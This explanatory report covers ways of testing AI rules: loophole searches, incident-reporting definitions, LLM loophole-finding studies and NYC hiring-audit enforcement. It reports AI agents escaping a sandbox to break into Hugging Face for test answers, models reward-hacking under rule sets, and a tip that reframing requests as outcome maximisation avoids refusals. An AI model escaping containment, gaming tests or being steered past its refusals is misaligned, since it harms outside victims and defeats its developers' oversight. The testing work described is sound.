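The robotaxi company Cruise gave investigators only part of the truth about a crash in San Francisco in October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise described the collision to regulators but left the dragging out of its early written reports. A law firm hired by Cruise found that staff had relied on a video to show officials the dragging, but internet connection problems may have kept them from seeing it. Cruise later paid a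 $1.5 million federal civil penalty, a $500,000 criminal fine and $112,500 to a state commission. California also suspended its permits within a month of the crash, which probably cost the company far more than the penalties. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

Prosecutors are now testing how far the law covers misleading statements about AI safety. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), from the California Attorney General's Office, announces a lawsuit against OpenAI over cybersecurity incidents. The suit alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

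A tester can look for these signs:

| Way round | Sign that gives it away |
|---|---|
| Nominal human reviewer | The reviewer approves almost everything within seconds |
| Research label | The research unit publishes little, and its models or data turn up in products |
| Lighter category | Sales material promotes a use that the compliance file excludes |
| Staying under a threshold | Results or incident costs cluster just below the line |
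| Good behaviour only in tests | Results change when the tester varies the setting without notice |
| Friendly judge | The company changes assessor after a bad result |
| Delegated checking | The overseer's file holds only the company's own documents, and they predate the latest design change |
| Delay | Each answer raises a new technical question, and deadlines pass without a document |
| Partial truth | The written account stops earlier than the raw logs or video |
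| Moving the line | The party that proposed a definition falls just outside it |

### Attacking a rule at the desk

Schneier's comparison with code suggests a way to test a draft rule. For each definition, exemption and threshold, the tester looks for the cheapest conduct that would appear lawful but defeat the rule's purpose. The tester then estimates its cost, fixes the wording and repeats the test.

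Definitions take the most patience to check because their effects appear elsewhere in the text. For *Legal Zero-Days*, Sadler and Sherburn (2025) asked lawyers to plant flaws in real statutes. One lawyer slightly narrowed some technical definitions. The new versions still matched the ordinary meaning of the words and would have looked normal even to lawyers with some knowledge of the legislation. Only someone who traced how the definitions affected each duty would notice that the statute now permitted conduct one would expect to be illegal.

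Consider this invented rule:

> A developer must report a serious incident within 72 hours of confirming it. A serious incident is an event in which a deployed model causes more than $1 million of damage. Events in the course of research are exempt.

Its purpose is to let an agency warn other developers quickly when a model acts outside its operator's control.

| Wording | Cheapest way round | Repair |
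|---|---|---|
| "confirming" | Never close the internal inquiry | Start the clock at reasonable suspicion |
| "deployed" | Keep the riskiest model for internal use | Cover every model the developer runs |
| "causes" | Have a person approve each action, then blame the person | Use "contributes to", and disregard human approval |
| "$1 million" | Record one event as several, one per customer | Add connected events together, and include loss of control without damage |
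| "research" | Call the whole project research | Exempt only tests that the developer logged beforehand |

Leaving an inquiry open costs nothing, so that gap comes first. Reorganising a company to fit a definition takes lawyers and months, and fewer firms will bother. With all five repairs, the rule might read:

> A developer must report a serious incident within 72 hours after any employee or contractor has reasonable grounds to suspect one. A serious incident is an event, or a set of connected events, in which a model run by the developer contributes to more than $1 million of damage, or takes unauthorised actions that its operator cannot promptly stop. The duty applies even if a human approved the action. It does not cover events confined to a test that the developer logged beforehand.

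On a second pass, the cheapest way round the rule is to switch off monitoring, because a company that doesn't monitor never has grounds to suspect anything. The rule therefore also needs a minimum standard of monitoring. The company could also log all its internal work as one endless "test", so each log entry should name the model, the behaviour under test and an end date. The tester should then check that these repairs have not made everything reportable by trying harmless events, such as a coding assistant that deletes the wrong file and stops when told. Testing can stop when the cheapest remaining way round the rule costs a company more than complying.

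### Searching for loopholes with language models

Language models can do some of this search, and this has been tested mainly on tax law. In *Can AI expose tax loopholes?*, Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025) used a language model to help translate tax rules into formal logic, and a planning program to try out ways of structuring a multinational company. They compared plans in which the company did the same business in the same countries. Such plans should produce roughly equal after-tax profits, so a sharp jump suggests a loophole. The most profitable group of plans used two Dutch provisions that underlie the "Dutch sandwich", a famous tax avoidance scheme. But the researchers had chosen the relevant laws in advance, so the program had much less to search than a real adviser would.

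In *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) gave models the goals, background facts and legal texts behind 36 known tax schemes and asked for complete strategies. An expert judged that 11 of the 36 strategies from OpenAI's o1-preview worked, as did 7 of the 36 from Anthropic's Claude 3.5. One of o1-preview's strategies appeared to be entirely new. The models were poor at rejecting bad ideas. When the researchers altered each scheme so that it could not work, Claude 4 still judged 20 of the 36 viable. So a lawyer has to check the output, at rates that can exceed $1,000 an hour.

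Finding a flaw without knowing the goal was harder. On Sadler and Sherburn's altered statutes, the best of six models found the planted flaw 10% of the time, with a margin of error larger than the score. Each puzzle accepted only one answer, so a model got no credit for finding a different real loophole. The models were from 2024 and 2025, and current ones would very probably do better.

In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) trained models to find high-scoring plans under 32 real sets of rules. They removed amendments that had closed known loopholes and simulated the results of acting under the old text. The model proposed a plan, received a reward based on the plan's score, and adjusted. Whenever it found an exploit, the system added a patch and the model tried again. Nobody asked the model to look for loopholes, but its plans exploited ones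 addressed by 61.25% of the removed amendments. In a simulation of airline pricing, one plan exploited gaps addressed by nine of the ten real amendments.

Training helped less than that figure suggests. Sampling many plans from the untrained model matched 53.75%, and on invented rules with planted loopholes, at least one method without training did as well as training or better. The real loopholes were also public, so the model may have remembered some. Even so, a tester with an ordinary model and no budget for training could expect useful leads. The tester should phrase the task as maximising an outcome, because models often refused direct requests for loopholes but almost never refused tasks phrased this way.

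Liu and colleagues found that multiplying the penalties by up to 20 delayed the first exploit but barely reduced how many the model found, perhaps because a plan that keeps to the letter of the rule seldom triggers a penalty. They also found that many patches blocked the visible behaviour but left the mechanism intact, so the model adapted its plan to the new wording. In the invented rule, banning the phrase "under investigation" would be such a patch, while starting the clock at suspicion would remove the benefit of an open inquiry.

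### Whether publishing such lists teaches evasion

Publishing general ways of getting round a rule, such as relabelling a product as research, mostly informs the overseer. Companies could use the same information as instructions, but those most able to do so already employ lawyers to find loopholes, while an agency with two analysts may have nobody doing that work.

Publishing a specific, working loophole in a current law could help firms that would never have found it. Blair-Stanek and colleagues released only five of their 36 schemes and shared the full set with researchers at the US tax agency. Liu and colleagues based their real-world cases on loopholes that institutions had already patched. The tax agency itself publishes a register of abusive schemes but leaves out the detail needed to carry them out. Testers of AI laws could likewise publish the type of weakness and its warning signs,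 and give the exact steps first to whoever can change the rule.

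## Testing incident reporting

An event that falls outside a law's definition of an incident never enters the reporting channel, however well the channel works. So the definitions are the first thing to test, and small differences in their wording can change which events are reported.

### What the laws require

California, New York and Illinois use the same four categories of critical safety incident. Compromised weights, loss of control and catastrophic risk count only once harm has occurred, while the fourth category, in which a model deceives its developer, requires no harm. Under the definitions, which Counsel Stack reproduces, the catastrophic category has thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion. The model must also have given expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human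 oversight.

California's law has a second, slightly wider definition for its whistleblower rules. In the version FindLaw publishes, this definition also covers stolen weights that lead only to property damage. It affects which employees the law protects, but not what a company must report.

New York's definition was originally wider. The bill that its legislature passed in June 2025 covered stolen weights, failed controls and models acting without a user's request, even if nobody was hurt, as long as the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. An amendment, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed that text before it took effect and replaced it with California's four categories. Illinois adopted the same categories. Its governor signed the law on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar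 on Frontier AI*, ten days before the Hugging Face breach became public.

The EU's AI Act uses the term "serious incident". Article 3(49) defines it as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes:

- death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
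- serious harm to property or the environment.

The reporting duty in Article 73 of the EU AI Act applies to providers of high-risk systems already on the European market, so it does not cover an unreleased model under test. A serious injury to one person is enough to trigger the duty, even if nobody lost control of the system, but a near miss is not. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models report to the Commission's AI Office under a separate article.

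The laws also differ in when the reporting period begins. The table draws on Counsel Stack, New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), the Illinois General Assembly and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*.

| | When the clock starts | Limit for the company | Limit for the authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | The developer discovers the incident | 15 days | None |
| New York | The developer determines that an incident has occurred, or has facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours | None |
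| Illinois | The developer has facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours | None |
| EU | The provider (or sometimes the user) becomes aware of the incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or disrupted infrastructure | Appropriate measures within 7 days |

All three states also have the 24-hour rule for imminent risks. In the EU, a provider must report as soon as it establishes that the AI system probably caused the incident, and no later than the limit in the table.

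Because of the "or" in New York's rule, a company might argue that its 72 hours run from its own formal determination, even if its engineers had good grounds a week earlier to believe an incident had occurred. Illinois uses only the reasonable-belief test, which rules out that argument.

California's Office of Emergency Services may let developers follow an equivalent federal reporting rule instead of the state's. New York has the same option but requires developers to send the state a copy. California does not, so it could stop receiving reports through its own channel even if every developer obeyed the law.

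Article 73 of the EU AI Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026. A package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). It postponed the obligations for many high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and for those in already regulated products to 2 August 2028 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). A tester should check which date governs reporting for a system before counting a missing report as a failure.

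The AI Office now receives incident reports when the same company makes both the AI system and the general-purpose model underneath it. National authorities still receive most of the others.

### Replaying past incidents

Gomez and colleagues tested their own set of rules on ten past incidents to see whether it would have caught them. They compared 27 possible criteria from AI laws, incident databases and fields such as public health and finance, and chose eight. They classified an incident as "escalate" if it needed international coordination, "alert" if other countries should know about it or might need help, or "discard".

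The eight criteria form a flowchart. An assessor first asks whether AI was a cause, and then whether existing law excludes the field, as it often does for military uses. Three kinds of event are escalated immediately, even if nobody has been harmed: help with a weapon of mass destruction, theft of weights, and loss of the developer's control. For anything else, the assessor checks whether the incident shares a root cause with earlier ones, and if so scores the group together. The assessor then identifies the type of harm and rates its severity on a five-level scale. The remaining criteria cover spread across borders, irreversible damage in other countries, and near misses that reveal a weakness in other systems.

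For each incident, the researchers asked whether the criteria would have triggered escalation, at which step, and on what evidence available at the time. They then varied details, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the result would change.

| Incident | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| State-sponsored hackers use Claude Code for espionage | Escalate | Immediate trigger |
| Users make sexualised images of real people with Grok | Escalate | Severe when grouped |
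| Researchers find an exposed database on Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert | Near miss |
| Chatbot users suffer psychological harm | Escalate | Severe when grouped |
| A coding agent publicly targets a programmer who rejected its work | Alert | Wider warning, limited harm |
| Indian authorities disrupt an alleged ricin plot | Discard | AI's role unconfirmed |
| An army reportedly uses AI to identify targets | Discard | Military exclusion |
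| OpenAI allegedly fails to warn police about a user who later carries out a school shooting | Discard | AI not a cause |
| Russian military intelligence funds AI-assisted influence campaigns | Escalate | Pattern, spread and irreversibility |
| A pro-Russian network plants disinformation in AI training data | Escalate | Pattern, spread and irreversibility |

In total, there were five escalations, two alerts and three discards. The criteria worked best on sudden, severe events in which AI played a clear part, such as the espionage campaign.

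Gomez and colleagues trace the harder cases to the three layers that reporting depends on, which are data, definitions and triggers, in that order. A gap in an early layer disables the later ones. For example, the severity scale had no suitable entry for distress or emotional dependence, so lowering the threshold would not have solved the problem. In the case of the Russian campaigns, the gap was in the data. AI developers could not have identified the campaigns even by pooling all their records, and it was intelligence analysts, journalists and independent auditors who did.

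The paper identifies four patterns in current laws that lead to missed cases. Most triggers require confirmed harm, but a developer that sees its weights being stolen may never learn what the thief does with them. The World Health Organization avoids this problem with smallpox by requiring countries to report even a single case.

Laws also assess incidents one at a time. At its peak, Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour. Each image might rate only two or three on the severity scale, but millions of them together do severe harm.

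Some reporting thresholds are hard to apply. To use the EU's fundamental-rights category, a provider would have to list every relevant obligation and work out what a breach of each would look like in its own data. SB 53's two numerical thresholds are clear, but so high that a cyber breach that caused documented psychological harm to 10,000 users could fall below both.

Finally, existing rules apply to events with a beginning and an end, which some harms lack. OpenAI has disclosed that around 500,000 people who use ChatGPT each week show signs of serious mental-health risk. Regulators may not hear about such a harm if it doesn't count as an incident, but counting it would mean reporting it constantly. Gomez and colleagues suggest that developers report abnormal rises in a particular harm, much as banks monitor fraud losses and escalate when these exceed a set tolerance. That would require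 agreed categories and continuous monitoring, whereas companies now publish occasional studies with their own definitions.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has more usable thresholds. Gomez and colleagues quote several, including that an incident affects more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients, lasts over 24 hours, reaches two or more member states, or costs more than €100,000. Firms must also add together incidents with the same root cause. A bank can apply these thresholds because it already knows how many customers lost service and for how long. Triggers for reporting AI incidents could also use facts in the developer's own records, such as how long a model ran outside its controls or how many outside systems it reached.

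The replay is weaker evidence than the analysis around it. Gomez and colleagues chose the incidents, wrote the criteria, applied them and judged whether the results were right, and they acknowledge that other assessors might have decided differently. The scoring is also hard to follow in two cases. The Grok images and the psychological harm were both rated "escalate", although neither reached level four in any category, which the criteria normally require for escalation. Grouping the events apparently raised the score, but the paper gives no rule for adding up harms of different types. Because the ten cases include no trivial events, the test also doesn't measure how often the criteria would raise false alarms.

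A stronger replay would give these jobs to different people. One person would draw incidents at random from a database and add some harmless ones. Several others, who had not helped draft the rules, would each apply them to the evidence available on the first, fifth and fifteenth days. Frequent disagreement would reveal a weakness in the rules, since a company could choose whichever reading suited it.

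Testers should also apply SB 53 to past incidents. On a plain reading, none of the five escalated incidents clearly qualifies for reporting. None is a single event known to have caused 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and none involved a model deceiving its own developer. Some chatbot users have died, but it would be hard to classify their conversations as a loss of control.

### The Hugging Face breach as an unplanned test

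Events sometimes test a law before anyone has planned a test. Some of the dates below come from *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), a legal commentary that appeared within days of the breach.

- By mid-July 2026, OpenAI was running an internal test of hacking ability on agents built from GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model. It had turned off the filters that block dangerous requests and closed off the agents' access to the internet. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face to obtain the answers to the test.
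- On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had breached its systems.
- On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that the agents were its own.
- On 22 August, Chen (2026), in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, reported that OpenAI wanted SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards".
- On 9 September, Pho reported the state's position that the breach had not met the law's threshold.
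- On 18 November, the Governor of California published recommendations that included wider incident reporting, along with a shutdown power.

Arnold and Llerena check whether the definition required OpenAI to report the breach. Three categories do not apply because the breach injured nobody and did limited financial damage. The remaining category, deception, has three conditions.

The model must have used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The agents bypassed restrictions and tried to pass the test with stolen answers, but they may simply have used every available means to solve the task. The public accounts did not show whether the agents tried to hide their actions.

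The deception must also have happened outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". Arnold and Llerena think this condition is arguably met, because OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking in a closed environment and, as far as they know, had not planned for an attack on a real company. A company's lawyer could reply that a hacking test with the safety filters off is designed to elicit hacking.

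Last, the event must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest condition to satisfy. Greater hacking ability makes the possible consequences of an agent's actions more severe, but so do most improvements in AI, and this breach was far from causing mass casualties.

A report is compulsory only if all three conditions hold, so moderate doubts about each can make it unlikely that the law requires one. If a lawyer gives the first condition a 60% chance of being met, and each of the others a 60% chance if those before it are met, the chance that a report is required is only about 22%. Arnold and Llerena point out that the conditions are also partly circular. People may be unable to tell whether an event involved deception or greater risk without the information that a report is supposed to provide.

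The breach tested only whether an event would be reportable under the law. It doesn't show whether California's officials would have read a report or acted on it. The law also played no part in exposing the breach. Hugging Face found it and made it public, but a victim with a weaker security team might never have noticed it.

Even a compulsory report would have contained little. California asks for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement", and whether it involved internal use of a model. Arnold and Llerena list what else an overseer would need to know, including how hard the escape was, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether similar incidents had happened before. This suggests an inexpensive test. The tester writes the shortest lawful report of a real incident, gives it to an analyst and asks whether the incident is urgent. If the analyst can't tell,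 the form needs more fields.

The state had other ways to get answers. California's Attorney General subpoenaed OpenAI, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. But prosecutors can only investigate events they have heard about.

The governor's announcement mentions dozens of recent incidents in which AI models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms, so testers no longer have to rely on a single famous case. If the state proposes a new definition, testers could apply it to a random sample of these incidents before the legislature votes.

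### The case for narrow triggers

A wider definition has drawbacks. People who are still containing an incident may have to stop and write about it. If the findings of a risk assessment can trigger a report, companies have a reason to do fewer assessments or less thorough ones, as Arnold and Llerena warn. A government file on how AI companies' controls have failed would also be a target for theft. And a broad rule can add so much to the agency's workload that it catches less than it would under a narrow one.

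Suppose an agency has two analysts, who can each study 200 reports a year. A narrow reporting rule covers only 30% of serious incidents but produces 50 reports a year, and the analysts study them all. A broad rule covers 95% of serious incidents and produces 2,000 reports, of which the analysts have time for 400. If they pick reports at random, they study only 19% of serious incidents, fewer than under the narrow rule. With four analysts, the figure rises to 38%. Sorting the reports by urgency would also help, if they contain enough information. So a legislature that broadens a reporting rule without paying for more staff may reduce the share of serious incidents that analysts study.

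This is a good argument against requiring long reports on everything, but a weaker one against short notices. Arnold and Llerena propose light reporting duties for a broad range of events and detailed ones for the narrow categories in today's laws. A company could send a brief notice at once and a fuller account after containing the problem, or cover less urgent events in a periodic report. This design seems right to me, but the agency's capacity still has to be tested with a realistic number of notices.

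### Estimating what goes unreported

Tests that use replays or real incidents cover only events that somebody knows about. To estimate how many incidents go unreported, a tester can compare two lists of incidents and see how many appear on both. Ecologists estimate fish populations in the same way, by marking the fish in one catch and counting how many marked fish appear in the next.

Suppose an agency received 40 reports of incidents in a year. An independent database, compiled from news stories and users' complaints, lists 30 incidents that meet the same legal definition, and 12 appear on both lists. Companies therefore reported 12 of the database's 30 incidents, or 40%. If those 30 are a fair sample of all incidents, companies reported about 40% of the total, and the total is about 100:

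40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100.

The two lists contain 58 different incidents, so about 42 appear on neither. Because the numbers are small, the 95% confidence interval for the reporting rate is wide, from about 25% to 58%, which puts the total number of incidents between 69 and 163.

The larger danger is that the lists are not independent. Publicity makes an incident more likely to enter the database, and it also makes a company more likely to report, since concealment has become pointless. Suppose there were really 200 incidents, 40 of them well publicised:

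| | Incidents | Reported | In the database | On both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publicised | 40 | 20 | 22 | 11 |
| Quiet | 160 | 20 | 8 | 1 |
| Total | 200 | 40 | 30 | 12 |

The totals are the same as before, so the formula still gives 100 incidents and a reporting rate of 40%, but the true rate is 20% overall and 12.5% for quiet incidents. When lists overlap because of publicity, the formula overstates the reporting rate.

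Lists can also overlap too little, which makes the formula overstate the total. This happens if employees send incidents to the database because their company has failed to report them. Missed matches have the same effect. If the tester misses three of the 12, the estimate rises from 100 to 133.

Applying the formula separately to publicised and quiet incidents helps. In the example, this gives 40 and 160, which add up to the correct total. But the 160 depends on a single match, and a second match would halve it. A third list, perhaps from insurers, would be another check. Comparing lists cannot count incidents that had no chance of appearing on any of them, such as those known only to a few employees who kept quiet. To count those, an auditor would have to sample the company's internal logs.

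Outsiders can't make this comparison in California because the reports are confidential. The agency would have to make it or let a legislature's auditor do so. Either one would also have to remove database entries that fall outside the legal definition. The AI Incident Database, from which Gomez and colleagues drew most of their cases, includes alleged harms and is much broader than any of the state laws.

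### Sending marked test reports

A tester can find out what happens inside the agency by sending invented reports through the real channel and timing each step. Each report carries a mark, such as an agreed reference number, so that a few senior officials can recognise it and stop the test before anyone calls the police or briefs the governor. The analysts who handle the reports don't know about the test.

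The tester needs written permission before the test. Illinois, for example, forbids developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so a company should not send a dummy report on its own initiative. The reporting sections of the three state laws do not require agencies to test their channels, so the agency's leadership or the legislature would have to request a test.

| Step to time | It ends when | Legal limit |
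|---|---|---|
| Delivery | An alert reaches an analyst | None |
| Reading | The analyst grades the report's urgency | None |
| Passing on | Somebody with power to act receives it | EU authorities must notify the Commission immediately; the states have discretion |
| Acting | An official records a decision | Seven days in the EU; none in the states |

The reports should vary in ways likely to cause trouble. One could arrive on the evening before a public holiday. Another could come from a member of the public, since the states' agencies may review such reports but don't have to. A third could describe a minor incident and be amended a week later to describe a serious one, which would show whether anyone rereads a file after grading it. In Europe, a tester could send a national authority a report that belongs with the AI Office and see whether it gets there.

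Twelve reports spread over six months would add little work for a small office. However, even if officials handled all twelve correctly, the true failure rate could still be as high as 22%.

There will be little official information about how these channels perform for some time. California's yearly summaries begin on 1 January 2027, New York's begin a year later, and Illinois must publish its first by 1 January 2029. All three laws require information only on incidents that officials have reviewed. A report that nobody opened would therefore be missing from the published figures, so a tester should also ask each agency how many reports it has received.

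## Testing disclosure rules and complaint lines

A disclosure rule depends on outsiders reading what companies publish, and a complaint line lets them report what they find. Researchers and state auditors have tested both under New York City's Local Law 144, which covers hiring software. Few AI laws have been tested as much, or in as many ways, and the testers found faults at almost every step.

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to get an independent "bias audit" before they use an automated tool to help decide whom to hire or promote. They must renew the audit every year, publish a summary on their website and tell candidates about the tool. The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio, the share of one group that the tool selects divided by the share it selects from the most-selected group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the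 women's ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. Under a federal rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio far below 0.8 and still comply.

### Counting what employers published

For Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell University students acted as job seekers in autumn 2023. They searched each employer's website and its pages on two job sites for up to 30 minutes. Across 391 employers, the students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers with jobs open in New York City, 14 had published an audit.

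The compliance rate could be anywhere from 5%, if the law covered all 267 employers, to 100%, if it covered only the 14 that published. Searching more websites would not narrow that range, because an employer with no duty to publish looks the same from outside as one breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this state of public knowledge "null compliance".

The uncertainty comes from the law's scope. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Two employers using the same software can therefore have different duties, and each decides privately whether the law applies to its use. As Fisher Phillips points out, an employer whose managers play the predominant role can properly say that the law does not cover it. Of the 26 firms that answered the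 researchers' follow-up emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

Some employers may have disclosed nothing because the law led them to avoid the tools, which may count as a success. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) describes employers that did this, and one firm told Wright and colleagues that it used the tools everywhere except for jobs in New York City. The students also missed some documents. The follow-up emails produced two more audits, and the students could not see notices sent only to applicants because they did not apply for jobs.

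Other silent employers may be hiding bad results. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for one continuous violation, but a discrimination lawsuit can cost much more. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. Yet people in the auditing industry, interviewed for a companion study, said many tools on the market, if not most, fall below that threshold. Several said clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. These accounts are hearsay from a small industry, but they are consistent with how few low ratios appear in the published audits.

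An overseer with legal powers can find out what the students could not. Suppose the agency picked 40 of the 253 silent employers at random, demanded their software contracts and hiring instructions, and found that ten were using a covered tool without publishing an audit. That would suggest about 63 violators among the 253, with a 95% interval of 36 to 102, and would narrow the range for the compliance rate from 5–100% to 12–28%. Because an employer's silence may be lawful, legislators could also require every large employer to state publicly whether it uses a covered tool. The state could then punish false statements.

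### Reading the audits themselves

A published audit can still reveal very little. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected all the audits they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, a total of 116 in 44 reports. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central collection. Some employers overwrote old audits by posting new ones at the same web address. One report disappeared before the researchers had saved a proper copy, so they left it out.

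Most reports used records of real applicants, but 16% used "test data", which the law allows when an employer has too few real records. In some of these, the auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. An audit like that will tend to show equal treatment whatever the tool does. Even an audit of real records may reveal little about the employer that posts it, because employers using the same vendor's tool can pool their data. Readers often couldn't tell how much of the data, if any, came from that employer.

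In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and the calculations left those people out. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. Suppose a group has *a* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and another *x* applicants have no recorded group. If all *x* belonged to this group, its true selection rate would lie between

*s* ÷ (*a* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) ÷ (*a* + *x*).

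For example, suppose a tool selects 40 of 100 known applicants from one group and half of the most-selected group, so the published ratio is 0.8. If another 50 applicants are unaccounted for and all belong to the first group, that group's selection rate could be anywhere from 27% to 60%, and its ratio from 0.53 to 1.2. On the assumption that all missing applicants belong to one group, 70% of the ratios that Gerchick and colleagues could check might really be below 0.8. They acknowledge that this assumption is extreme, since it is unlikely to be true. When they instead spread the missing applicants across groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%.

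More than half of the audits (53%) reported at least one ratio below 0.8, whereas the earlier study found nine such ratios in 386. The samples differ, and the first figure counts audits while the second counts individual ratios. The earlier reports contained about 30 ratios each. If each ratio independently had a 2.3% chance of falling below 0.8, about half of such reports would contain at least one that did. Testers who quote a failure rate should therefore specify what they counted.

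Several faults were visible without access to the software. The law defines the impact ratio so that it cannot exceed 1, but 54% of the audits reported at least one ratio above 1. Some tables gave a selection rate that did not match the numbers of applicants beside it. In 86% of the audits, the researchers could not find the date the tool was first used, which the law requires employers to disclose. Only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 were followed by a new one in 2024, though some employers may have stopped using the tool. A clerk with a checklist could check every new audit for all of these faults within a day of its publication.

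Other weaknesses come from the law's design. Cen and Alur's *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules largely let auditors decide how to get access to a tool and what evidence to collect. An audit can therefore follow every rule and still provide little evidence of whether the tool discriminates. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, who work for a firm that sells software for these audits, raise similar concerns about the required metrics and data in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025).

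### Testing the enforcer

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relies mostly on complaints to enforce the law. The New York State Comptroller, an elected official whose office audits public bodies, examined the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. According to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog* (2026), the Comptroller published the audit on 2 December 2025, and the department had received only two complaints about hiring tools in that period.

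The auditors tested the complaint process by calling 311, the city's general hotline, with complaints about automated hiring tools. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) gives the results of 12 calls. Operators sent three to the right department and eight to the state's Labor Department, and told one caller to take the complaint to the employer.

Three out of 12 is 25%, with a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 53%. The sample is far too small to measure the hotline precisely, but even at the top of that range, almost half of callers would never reach the department.

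Misrouting cannot be the main reason for the lack of complaints, though. If both real complaints came by phone and one call in four gets through, about eight people called in two years, or about 22 at the lowest plausible routing rate. New York City has millions of workers, so nearly all potential complaints must be lost before anyone calls. This may be because ordinary applicants never learn that a tool was involved. Even the Cornell students, who had training and knew what to look for, often couldn't find the documents.

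The auditors also repeated one of the department's checks. The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same set and found at least 17 potential problems. If all 17 were real and included the department's one, the department's detection rate was about 6%. The auditors called these problems "potential", so an investigation might not confirm them all. If it confirmed only eight, including the department's one, the rate would still be 12.5%. The department didn't use its formal workbook for such reviews or consult the city's technology office, though it could have done both.

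All 32 companies came from lists of employers with published audits, which Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled. The department's review therefore could not have caught a company that had published nothing.

Timko and Schmidt describe the department's reply in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Their firm conducts bias audits and so has an interest in stricter enforcement, but their account agrees with DLA Piper's where the two overlap. The department accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised clearer instructions for complainants, staff training, better records and more technical help. It also said that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources kept it reliant on complaints.

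The first of those arguments is weak, because a law that may allow companies to disclose nothing will rarely produce evidence of widespread non-compliance. The department also declined to research why so few people complain, to create a process for finding violations without complaints, or to investigate all of the potential violations the auditors found. It agreed to repair the phone line but not to change the steps where most cases seem to get lost. Wright and colleagues thought that the law gave the department no power to investigate without a complaint, but the Comptroller concluded that it does.

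The department has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). It also has a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and algorithmic decisions are among its priorities. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine's strategy for AI emphasises enforcing existing laws. A bill introduced in May 2026 would create an AI oversight office inside the department, with an online complaints portal. intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 919* (2026) lists the bill as still in committee.

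None of this shows whether a caller to 311 now reaches the right desk. Another 12 calls could test that. If seven got through, up from three in the first test, the improvement could still be due to luck. Nine would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The callers should use new wording, in case operators have learned to recognise the old script. The Comptroller does return to some subjects. City & State (2026) reports that a follow-up audit of the city's own use of AI found the city still relied on agencies to report their own tools.

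### How a covert test works

The calls to 311 were a simple covert test. More elaborate tests need false identities. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has long experience of creating them. GAO tested Energy Star, the government's label for energy-efficient products, by inventing four manufacturing companies and their employees. Its investigators enrolled the companies as partners in the programme and then submitted 20 fictitious products.

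A false identity should be just good enough to pass the checks a real applicant would face. If investigators build an elaborate company with years of accounts, officials' failure to spot it may show only that the investigators are skilled. If the identity is too thin, officials may reject it for reasons unrelated to the fault being tested.

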